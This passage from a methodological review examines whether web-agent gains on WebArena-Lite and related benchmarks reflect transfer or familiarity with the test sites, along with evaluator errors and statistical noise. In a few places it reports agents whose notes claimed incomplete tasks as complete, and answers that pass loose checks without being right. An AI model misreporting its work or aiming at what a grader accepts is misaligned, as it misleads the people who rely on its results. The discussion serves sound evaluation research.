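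In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on other sites in the exact prompt format of the test, and its score on the 154-task version of WebArena-Lite fell from 27.1% to 20.3%. This is a counterexample to the idea that practice with the format is enough to raise the score.

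## Whether the WebArena-Lite websites were really unseen

Weasel and VeriEnv exclude WebArena's websites from their training data, but the best-known gains on WebArena-Lite come from agents that practised on those websites before the test. These gains measure how well an agent can learn five particular sites, which is WebArena-Lite's intended purpose, not how well it would do on a site it hasn't practised on.

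### WebRL

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 4.8% to 42.4%, or from 8 tasks to 70. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely.

1. The model imitates the 1,186 scripted trajectories that come with WebArena-Lite.
2. GPT-4o writes new tasks for the same websites, using tasks that the model has failed as examples.
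3. Another model, the critic, estimates how likely the agent is to complete each new task. Qi and colleagues keep the tasks with an estimate between 5% and 75%, and GPT-4o removes those that are impossible on WebArena's sites.
4. The agent attempts 500 of the tasks that are left. A language model trained for the purpose decides whether each attempt succeeded, and it is right about 80% of the time.
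5. The agent trains on these attempts and on some of its earlier successes. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for eight rounds in all.

Neither filter in step 3 checks whether a new task resembles a test task. One task that GPT-4o wrote is to find the order quantities in the shop's bestseller report for 1 to 31 January 2022. It needs the same report and nearly the same steps as WebArena-Lite's bestseller question about January 2023, so an agent that has learned to do it has already learned most of what the test question requires.

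### WebAgent-R1

The agent in *WebAgent-R1* also starts by imitating recorded runs on the test sites. The paper reports 9,460 "trajectories", close to the 9,522 steps in WebArena-Lite's scripted set, so they are probably steps from the same runs. The agent then practises on the 647 WebArena tasks outside WebArena-Lite, and WebArena's fixed rules determine whether each attempt earns a reward.

For each task, the agent makes a group of attempts from the same starting page. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its advantage is A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful actions more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, the agent learns nothing from the group.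 A model that completes 6% of tasks would rarely produce a success to learn from, which is one reason to begin with imitation.

The table gives WebArena-Lite scores, in percent, at each stage of the two methods.

| Method and model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 20.6 | 42.4 |
| WebRL, Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7 | 23.0 | 49.1 |
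| WebAgent-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| WebAgent-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B has two starting scores because the WebAgent-R1 team measured the untrained model again and reported whichever result was higher.

*WebAgent-R1* treats the gains as evidence that language models need training on web data. That may be true, but the training and the test use the same sites, so these experiments can't separate learning about the web from learning about WebArena. The agent could also have learned what kind of answer passes WebArena's rules, which would raise its score without making it better at using websites.

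### The 647 training tasks and the 165 test tasks

Other teams have adopted the same split. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train on the 647 tasks and test on the 165. One reason they give for using the smaller test is that WebArena contains many similar tasks. The split keeps the exact test tasks out of training, but most of the tasks similar to them are in the training set.

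Each of the 165 test tasks uses a different one of WebArena's 241 templates. The training part shares all of these 165 templates except any whose only version is the test task. The other 76 templates appear only in the training part. If they have the average number of versions for a WebArena template, about 3.4, they account for roughly 256 of the 647 training tasks. The remaining 390 or so, about 60%, would be other versions of test tasks. For example, the test includes the January 2023 bestseller question, and the training part includes its other versions.

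An agent that has practised on a sibling task has learned the route to the right page, but not the answer, which changes with the date or the product. Knowing the route doesn't guarantee success, as GPT-4's inconsistency across versions of the same task shows. But finding the right page is a large part of many WebArena tasks, and on a new website the agent would have to do it from scratch.

Descriptions of an agent's training data are not always reliable. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from memory instead of retraining, states that WebRL trained on the rest of WebArena. Qi and colleagues describe training it on the scripted trajectories and on tasks written by GPT-4o. In both accounts WebRL trained on the test websites, so the difference affects only how close the practice tasks were to the test tasks.

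### MiRA's check for overlap

Large in-domain gains can have explanations other than similar tasks. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma3-12B with MiRA, a method that divides each task into smaller goals and rewards the agent for progress towards them. The model's score on WebArena-Lite rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. It had trained on WebArena's sites, with tasks from a pool of 1,573 written by a language model.

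Wang, Gooding and colleagues compared this pool with the 165 test tasks. They looked for matching wording, then for matching templates and filled-in details, then for similar meanings, and finally for tasks that start from the same state, need the same operations and end in the same way. After they removed the matches, no exact duplicates were left, and no pairs were above their similarity threshold. They acknowledge that some similar tasks may remain.

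MiRA's score is close to WebRL's, although WebRL's filters included no comparable check. An agent can apparently gain a great deal from practice on these sites without practising near-copies of the test tasks. The five sites also seem to support only a limited variety of tasks. In samples of 200 practice tasks per round, the share that differed clearly from earlier tasks fell from 74% in the first round to 8% in the sixth, though part of that fall comes from the method, which picks tasks similar to the agent's past failures.

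Wang, Gooding and colleagues also tested MiRA on all 812 WebArena tasks, where it scored 30.4%. They describe this as a broader test on the same sites and say that it is not evidence of transfer to independent websites.

### The same model with and without the test sites

The most useful experiment here changes only the source of the training data. Murty and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,695 runs from WebArena's sites, on 5,577 runs from 15 live sites, or on both. The live sites include GitHub, Amazon and Google Maps, so most of WebArena's sites have a counterpart among them. The table gives success rates on WebArena, in percent. The untrained model scored 1.0% overall.

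| Test site | Trained on WebArena's sites | Trained on live sites | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 26.3 | 9.6 | 25.4 |
| GitLab | 18.4 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Map | 15.6 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Shop administration | 11.5 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Shop | 13.0 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| All 812 tasks | 16.3 | 9.5 | 14.9 |

Training on the test sites raised the model's score by 15.3 points, and training on other sites raised it by 8.5, a little over half as much. Some of the 8.5-point gain probably came from practice with the action format.

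The rest of the gain depended on knowing the sites, and it was largest on the forum and GitLab. The live training data included GitHub, which does much the same job as GitLab, but this barely helped. The model trained on live sites completed only 5.6% of the GitLab tasks.

The map is the exception, since the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result. But adding live data to the WebArena data lowered the map score from 15.6% to 10.9%. Murty and colleagues suspect that Google Maps is the cause, because it can interpret loosely worded searches and WebArena's map can't. Qi and colleagues' agent learned that if a search for a pharmacy "within a 20-minute walking distance" of a university fails, it should search for a pharmacy near the university. Rewording a failed search is sensible anywhere, but the agent had to learn to do it here because of how WebArena's map search works.

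Murty and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. On 557 WebVoyager tasks on live sites, the untrained model scored 4.4%. It scored 28.1% after training on WebArena's sites and 35.2% after training on the live ones. So training on WebArena can help an agent on other sites, though training on those sites directly helps more.

### Training on WebArena and testing elsewhere

Two studies from 2026 use WebArena mainly for training and measure transfer on other benchmarks. *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) taught models about WebArena's sites in unusual detail. A program first explored the five sites and recorded 559 distinct page states and 794 transitions between them. The models then learned to describe these pages, explain what a marked button does, and predict how the page would change after a click. After that, they trained on 822 runs of complete tasks.

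One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 27 to 45 of 226 WebArena tasks (11.95% to 19.91%). Wang, Hao and Yang call this result in-domain. They selected the 226 tasks much as WebArena-Lite does, by taking one task per template and removing tasks that span several sites. On 388 WebVoyager tasks, which they call out-of-domain, the same model improved from 52 to 105 (13.40% to 27.06%).

The gain was larger on the unfamiliar sites than on the familiar ones, so in-domain training can teach an agent more than the quirks of its training sites. This doesn't show that knowing a site is useless, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and evaluators, and their gains aren't directly comparable.

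Lù and Reddy found the same with Qwen3.5-9B. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, explore WebArena's sites, write 3,000 tasks about what it found there and attempt them. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,322 runs that an LLM judge accepted. They call their WebArena result in-domain and the other four "fully out-of-distribution".

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Sites |
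|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0% | 41.5% | The training sites |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | Partly the training sites |
| WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3% | 51.5% | New |
| WorkArena, level 2 | 2.2% | 9.7% | New |
| MiniWoB | 63.2% | 69.0% | New |

The label is too generous for *VisualWebArena*, one of the four. It has a shop, a forum and a classified ads site, and it builds on WebArena's set-up. Lù and Reddy's model had trained on a shop and a forum from that set-up. The VisualWebArena tasks were new to the model and depended more on images, but it had probably already seen many of the pages.

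The other three results are good evidence of transfer. The largest gain is on level 1 of WorkArena, at about 60 of 330 test runs, and ServiceNow's layouts and forms look nothing like WebArena's. Lù and Reddy attribute this gain to general skills such as filling in fields and reading tables. The WorkArena and MiniWoB scores therefore support the view that training on WebArena can produce a better web agent. The 41.5% on WebArena doesn't, because the model could have reached it by learning only those six sites.

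### Why ColorBrowserAgent's test is not zero-shot

An agent can also learn about a site without changes to its model. For *ColorBrowserAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people review an agent's failures on WebArena's sites and write down how each site works. This took less than a day and produced 52 tips: 18 for the shop's administration pages, 13 for GitLab, 9 for the shop, 7 for the map and 5 for the forum. As the agent works, the harness finds relevant tips, partly by matching the current page's URL, and shows them to the model, GPT-5.

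The agent then attempted WebChoreArena, a benchmark with longer tasks that demand more memory. It scored 34.4% without the tips and 47.4% with them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe this as a "strict zero-shot transfer setting" because nobody used WebChoreArena's tasks to write the tips.

The experiment tests new tasks on known sites. WebChoreArena extends WebArena, and the results cover the same shop, forum, administration pages and GitLab that the tips describe. The tips could help only because the sites were the same. On a website with other addresses and menus, the harness would have found few tips to show, and some of those might have been wrong.

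The result still shows that knowledge gained on simpler tasks carries over to harder ones on the same site, which is useful to a company that wants an agent for its own software. It also measures how much site knowledge helps a strong model. On WebArena-Lite, the full agent scored 72.6% and the agent without the tips scored 65.4%, a loss of about 12 tasks.

### What models know before any agent training

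WebArena's sites may not be entirely new to an agent that has never practised on them. The sites run on public software, and GitLab and Magento both have published manuals. A language model trained on web text has probably read parts of those manuals, along with tutorials and user questions.

There is little direct evidence of how much familiarity with the software helps, but comparing sites gives an indirect check. GitLab is far better known than Postmill, the program behind the forum, so if familiarity explained the scores, models should do better on GitLab. *WebAgent-R1* reports scores by site for two OpenAI models that the researchers did not train. On GitLab, o3 scored 46.7% and o4-mini scored 43.3%. On the forum, o3 scored 36.8% and o4-mini scored 47.4%. These scores show no clear advantage for GitLab, but the comparison is weak because the forum has few tasks, and they may be easier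 than GitLab's.

The gains from practice and tips suggest that what models have read about GitLab leaves a lot out. Lù and Reddy's model improved most on GitLab after training, by 18.8 points. ColorBrowserAgent's tips also helped most on GitLab, raising the score on WebChoreArena from 33.9% to 53.5%. GPT-5 probably would not have gained almost 20 points from 13 short tips if it had already known how to do everything they describe. Similarly, the GPT 5.5 agent failed the bestseller task on Magento until it had directions to the report.

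The model may also have learned some of this in pretraining but not used it until something prompted it to. This possibility weakens the comparison with a base model, because knowledge of the software may not raise both scores equally. A small model that can't write valid actions will score close to zero even if its pretraining data included a lot about GitLab. Training on other websites could teach it the action format, which would let it use what it had already learned about GitLab. Part of the gain would then come from pretraining but look like transfer. The risk is greatest for models that start near zero, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

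Commercial models raise a further doubt. o3 scored 39.4% on WebArena-Lite without any training by the researchers who tested it, more than most of the small models that had practised on the sites. But WebArena's tasks have been public since 2023, and outsiders can't check whether a company used them, or copies of the sites, in training. (The GPT 5.5 scores that Gan and colleagues audited are not directly comparable with o3's, because the harnesses differ.)

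The best reply to the whole objection is that ordinary users know the software too. A programmer who has used GitLab before will still find the projects at a new company unfamiliar. People will often send agents to well-known sites or sites built on common software, and an agent that has read the manual is better prepared for them.

The reply holds if the claim is that a score shows how an agent will do on a new installation of common software, but not if the claim is about websites that nobody has written about, such as a company's own booking system. To separate the two claims, a tester could put the same projects and tasks on an invented code platform with its own menus and compare the scores.

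### The studies sorted by what was new

The table groups the main results by what was new to the agent and gives success rates in percent. Only the last group tests zero-shot transfer, and only three of its rows test on WebArena or WebArena-Lite. The highest score in those three rows is 21.2%, about half of what the best small models reached after practice on the test sites. The models differ, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much that practice helps.

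*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* belongs in a separate group because its agent attempts each task several times in a row and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. By the last attempt, the agent has already seen both the site and the task.

| New to the agent | Study and model | Prepared on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* | The same task | WebArena | 36.3 | 51.4 |
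| Task | WebRL, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena's sites | WebArena-Lite | 4.8 | 42.4 |
| Task | *WebAgent-R1*, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena's sites | WebArena-Lite | 8.5 | 44.8 |
| Task | MiRA, Gemma3-12B | WebArena's sites | WebArena-Lite | 6.4 | 43.0 |
| Task | Murty and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena's sites | WebArena | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| Task | SynWeaver, Qwen3-VL-8B | WebArena's sites | WebArena, 226 tasks | 12.0 | 19.9 |
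| Task | Lù and Reddy, Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena's sites | WebArena, 381 tasks | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Task | ColorBrowserAgent, GPT-5 | Tips on WebArena's sites | WebChoreArena | 34.4 | 47.4 |
| Task and some sites | Lù and Reddy, Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena's sites | VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| Task and site | Murty and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Live sites | WebArena | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Task and site | Weasel, Qwen3-8B | Live sites | WebArena-Lite | 16.4 | 21.2 |
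| Task and site | VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | Rebuilt sites | WebArena-Lite | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Task and site | Murty and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena's sites | WebVoyager | 4.4 | 28.1 |
| Task and site | SynWeaver, Qwen3-VL-8B | WebArena's sites | WebVoyager | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Task and site | Lù and Reddy, Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena's sites | WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3 | 51.5 |

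## How accurate a WebArena-Lite success rate is

Training agents only on other websites raised their WebArena-Lite success rates by about 5 to 10 points. An error of a few points matters much more for gains of that size than for WebRL's gain of almost 38 points. Such an error can occur because the evaluator misjudged some runs or because the agent was lucky or unlucky.

### The audit of GPT 5.5's rejected runs

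Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings. People then reviewed all 468 runs that the automatic evaluator had rejected.

The reviewers changed a rejection to a success only if the records showed that the agent had completed the task. They accepted answers in a different format from the reference answer, answers with harmless extra text, and lists in a different order if the task didn't specify one. They also accepted changes to a site that the evaluator's rule had missed. They did not accept half-completed forms or answers that no page supported. They gave most weight to the site's own data and the screenshots, and least to the agent's notes about its progress. Unclear cases went to a second reviewer.

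The harness kept its running memory in all four settings and gave the model written directions in two of them.

| Setting | Accepted by the evaluator | Successful after review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 tasks, 5.45 points |
| 15 steps, directions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 tasks, 7.27 points |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 tasks, 8.49 points |
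| 25 steps, directions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 tasks, 7.27 points |

In total, the evaluator had wrongly rejected 47 of the 468 runs, or one in ten.

Two of the runs show what the reviewers had to decide. Task 35 asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent had found a time of about 3 hours 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in a form the harness couldn't execute, and the run ended as an error. Task 149 asks for a sales report for February. The agent entered the dates but stopped before running the report, although its notes recorded substantial progress.

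Gan and colleagues accept the rejection of task 149. They describe task 35 as solved in the browser but failed at the final step. A stricter reviewer could disagree about task 35, because a user who wanted the driving time might never have received it.

### Why the other runs failed

Gan and colleagues also looked for the first serious mistake in each of the 102 runs that still counted as failures in the best setting.

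| First serious mistake | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolled up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Ran out of steps before reaching the right page | 13 |
| Answered too early | 13 |
| Wrote an action that the harness couldn't execute | 9 |
| Left a form or edit unfinished | 8 |
| Repeated exactly the same action | 7 |
| Chose a wrong value, person or item | 6 |
| Other | 14 |

The nine invalid actions are weak evidence about whether GPT 5.5 understood the websites. The scrolling loops are a more basic weakness, because the agent did not detect that it was making no progress. GPT-4o often had the same problem in the first WebArena-Lite tests.

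Some failed runs completed much of the task. In 40 runs that used all 25 steps, the agent completed at most 56.2% of the task's checkable parts on average. Eight of these runs reached 80%, and none reached 100%. The agent's own notes were less reliable. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent recorded the task as fully complete.

### Runs that the evaluator wrongly accepted

Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs the evaluator had accepted, so their audit could only raise the scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for false successes on the original WebArena and estimated that its checks overstate success by 1.4 to 5.2%.

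In one task, the agent had to add the walking time from MIT to Harvard and the driving time from there to Boston's airport. The correct total was 63 minutes, but the LLM judge accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes and 8 minutes, which add up to 53. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer can also pass an agent that lists everything on the page. On tasks with no solution, an empty reply can pass, and an agent that does nothing scores 4.4%.

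WebArena-Lite may be more prone to some of these errors because 19 of its tasks were moved to looser checks, including 14 to an LLM judge. These checks should reject fewer correct answers but may accept more wrong ones.

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on both kinds of error. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, including runs that the official evaluators had accepted. When a second expert labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3%. The table gives success rates on WebArena according to the experts, WebArena's evaluator and GPT-4o as a judge.

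| Model | Experts | WebArena's evaluator | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

These percentages fit 78 runs per model (76 for Llama), which gives the following counts. WebArena's evaluator accepted 81 runs, and the experts agreed with 79.0% of those verdicts, so it wrongly accepted 17. It rejected 229 runs, 55 of them wrongly.

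If the evaluator was wrong about the same share of GPT 5.5's 51 accepted runs, about 11 of them would be false successes, and the corrected count would be 52 instead of 63, almost the same as the original. This estimate is rough, because GPT 5.5 is a much newer model and WebArena-Lite's checks are different. But the corrected rate of 38.2% is probably too high, since the correction only changed failures to successes.

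An LLM judge for every task would not have solved the problem. Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges on all five benchmarks, and at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The judges recognized more of the real successes than the official evaluators, which caught only 55.9%, but they often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. One agent was told to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this. These judges used models from early 2025 or before. Newer judges, such as the one used with WebArena-Pro's rubrics, do better.

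### A second audit of rejected runs

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 rejected runs from five benchmarks for web, office and desktop tasks. They judged 23 of the rejections (15.3%) to be wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the evaluator had rejected a successful run, and in the other seven the task was broken, for example because a search engine no longer worked.

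On WebArena, 5 of the 23 rejections (22%) were wrong. These runs came from AgentRewardBench, so they are mostly a second look at the same data. The rate is close to the 24% implied by the experts' labels there and about twice what Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite. WebArena-Lite's repaired checks may explain part of the difference, but with only 23 runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%.

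Dong and colleagues found no wrong rejections among 24 runs on WorkArena. WorkArena's evaluator checks the records stored in ServiceNow, whereas all five wrong rejections on WebArena involved the wording of an answer. A WebArena-Lite score is therefore probably more reliable for tasks that change something on a site than for tasks that ask a question, as long as the check covers every way of completing the task.

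Corrected scores also depend on the reviewers. Two groups of people and two language models each judged the same 104 runs. The share of rejections they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs. This set was harder to judge than usual because it included every run on which the two models had disagreed.

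### Chance on 165 tasks

Even with a perfect evaluator, the success rate would be somewhat uncertain, because the 165 tasks are only a sample of those that could be written for these websites. Another sample would have been a little easier or harder for the agent.

If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 30% on 165 tasks, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/165) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points, either way, so it runs from about 23% to 37%, a range of about 23 tasks.

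The interval does not account for the evaluator's errors. In the audit's best setting, human review raised GPT 5.5's score from 30.9% to 38.2%, as large a change as chance alone could plausibly cause.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives other formulas for questions that come in related groups, like the versions of one WebArena template, but WebArena-Lite has only one task per template.

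### The same agent, run again

An agent can also score differently on the same tasks because its language model's output varies randomly and sites sometimes time out. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran each of their agents three times on four of WebArena's sites. Their simplest agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, passed 101 of the 187 shop tasks at least once but only 79 all three times, so the results of 22 tasks varied between runs. With GPT-5.4-mini, the results of 35 tasks varied.

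Turning off the model's randomness doesn't make its scores repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at the setting meant to make the model's choices predictable, because small differences in the computation changed a few early words and the runs then diverged. The gap would probably be wider on WebArena-Lite, which has only 165 tasks.

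The three runs by Hajimiri and colleagues allow an estimate of how much WebArena-Lite results vary between runs of the same agent. If a task has mixed results over three runs, two of the three pairs of runs differ on it. Two runs of Gemini 3 Flash would therefore differ on about 15 of the 187 shop tasks (8%), and two runs of GPT-5.4-mini on 12%. At those rates, two runs on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks would differ on 13 to 21. Most of the gains and losses would offset each other, so the total number of successes would typically differ by about four. It would differ by more than seven to nine about one time in twenty.

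Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. By the same estimate, even unlimited runs would narrow a ±7-point interval only to about ±6 or ±6.5 points.

### Paired tests and an eight-task gain

When two agents attempt the same 165 tasks, a paired test uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. Tasks that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which agent is better.

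With 25 steps, GPT 5.5 passed 20 tasks only when it had written directions and 14 only when it didn't. If the directions had made no difference, each of these 34 tasks would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance that 34 tosses split 20 to 14 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.39. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they call a difference real. With 15 steps there were eight gains and five losses, which gives a p-value of 0.58. (The paper prints 0.549, which fits the seven gains and four losses among the tasks that had directions.)

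The paired data also give an interval for the gain. With b gains and c losses among n tasks, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which here is 3.5 points. The measured gain is 3.6 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 10 or 11. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would make the interval about 50% wider.

The directions probably had some effect. Results changed on 34 tasks, well above the 13 to 21 expected from running the same agent twice. On the 20 tasks that the agent passed only with directions, it took an average of 8.9 actions with them and 15.0 without them. But some directions were incomplete and led the agent to the wrong page.

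In the same audit, the running memory raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by eight tasks, from 23 to 31, and Weasel's training also raised Qwen3-8B's score by eight. If Qwen3.5-9B's two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the interval for the difference would run from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 13. A paired test could be more decisive, but its result depends on how many tasks the agent solved without the memory and failed with it.

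| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 13 | 0.23 |

An eight-task gain passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the agent lost no more than two tasks. That is unlikely if Qwen's results vary between runs as much as those of the models that Hajimiri and colleagues tested, because a net gain of eight among 13 to 21 changed tasks would include about three to six losses. An eight-task gain from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence. Gains in several models are stronger evidence, and Weasel's training helped all three models in its tests.

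Larger gains easily reach statistical significance. VeriEnv raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 5 tasks to 21. Even if the trained model failed all five tasks the base model had passed, there would be 21 gains and five losses, which gives a p-value of 0.003. Weasel's gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 9 tasks to 24, is also significant in the worst case.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a test needs to detect the expected gain. A similar calculation gives the number of tasks. If results changed on 15% of tasks, a tester would need about 500 tasks, three times as many as WebArena-Lite has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points from a single pair of runs.

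### Whether the errors cancel in a transfer test

The evaluator tends to miss a share of the successes, so it removes more points from the better model. The error therefore doesn't cancel when the base model's score is subtracted from the trained model's, as it would if the evaluator added or removed the same number of points for both.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) describes the general case, in which an evaluator accepts a fraction a of successful runs and a fraction f of failed ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is f + (a − f)p. If a and f are the same for both models, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (a − f). In the WebArena runs from AgentRewardBench, a is 64/119 = 0.54 and f is 17/191 = 0.09, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 4.5. An evaluator with the same error rates for both models therefore makes a gain look smaller but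 doesn't turn it into a loss.

The comparison becomes unreliable when a or f differs between the models. Suppose a base model and a trained model both complete 33 of the 165 tasks. The base model tends to answer in full sentences, and the evaluator accepts 70% of its successful runs. The trained model has learned to give bare answers, and the evaluator accepts 90%. If the evaluator accepts no failed runs, the scores are 23 and 30 tasks. The trained model appears to complete seven more tasks, although it is no better at using websites.

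On WebArena, the gap between the evaluator's count and the experts' count varies by model. The evaluator counted 19 fewer successful runs than the experts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only three fewer for Qwen2.5-VL. It also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o seven runs ahead. A lead of seven in 78 runs could be chance, but the difference between 19 and three is much harder to explain that way. Answer style is a likely cause. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, and the evaluator accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". It rejected an agent that gave the park's name in a full sentence.

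Training on recorded runs can change a model's answer style even when all the runs come from other websites, because the model also learns how the recorded agent ended its runs. Murty and colleagues' untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0% on WebArena, less than the 4.4% for an agent that does nothing, so a model that starts this low could gain about three points by learning to stop properly with an empty answer.

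The audit of GPT 5.5 shows how much wrong verdicts can change a comparison even when the model stays the same. The table gives the change in the number of tasks passed, before and after human review.

| Change | Evaluator | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Adding directions, 15 steps | 0 | +3 |
| Adding directions, 25 steps | +8 | +6 |
| From 15 to 25 steps, no directions | −6 | −1 |
| From 15 to 25 steps, with directions | +2 | +2 |

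Without directions, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks when given ten more steps, but five of those six losses were evaluator errors. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two step budgets directly, but evaluator errors would affect any comparison. A five-task shift is more than half of an eight-task gain, and it could go in either direction.

Li shows that correcting the trained model's score with evaluator error rates measured on the base model can make the comparison less accurate. The correction divides by (a − f), which magnifies any difference in the error rates between the two models. When Li tried it on successive versions of coding agents, using LLM judges, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

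It is safer to have people review both models' runs, including those the evaluator accepted. Comparing two models on WebArena-Lite this way means reviewing 330 runs, fewer than the 468 that Gan and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers should not know which model produced a run, since they have to make judgment calls like the one on task 35.

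## Whether skills carry over to new layouts and kinds of interaction

Even if people corrected every wrong verdict, a WebArena-Lite score would describe only five websites, each in a single design. The success rate doesn't show whether a failing agent has trouble finding pages, filling in forms or operating some control, or how the agent would do if a menu moved. Several teams therefore argued in 2026 that one success rate can't demonstrate transfer. Some keep the tasks fixed and change the website's design, while others score each skill separately.

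One argument against splitting up the score is that users want completed tasks, and an agent may pass tests of separate skills without being able to combine them.

### TimeWarp's six versions of each site

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive eras of web design, and the encyclopedia's first version follows Wikipedia's look in 2001. Version 6 is a plain, minimal layout. The articles, products and tasks stay the same across versions, so a difference in score comes from the design.

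The designs change what an agent has to do. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, and long articles have no table of contents. Version 5 of the news site hides the search box behind an icon, and version 5 of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. An average shop page has 4.4 clickable elements in the sparsest version and 34.7 in the densest. Ishmam and Marino reconstructed the designs from archived pages, partly with coding agents, so the reconstructions may not match the historical sites exactly.

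Of the 231 tasks, 103 are for testing. To make training data, people corrected a written plan for each training task on one version of the site, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then followed the plan on all six versions. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates, in percent, after training on runs from different versions.

| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
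|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's score on that version by one point, so a benchmark with only version 1 would have shown a small improvement. But the model lost about half of its successes on version 5, and its average score on the five versions it hadn't seen fell from 20.1% to 14.7%.

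Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, scored 1% or less on every version before training and between 7.1% and 18.1% after training on version 1. Its score on version 5 rose from 0.8% to 7.1%, which could be mistaken for transfer without the comparison to version 1, where it scored more than twice as high. Much of the gain may come from learning the action format, as with other models that start near zero.

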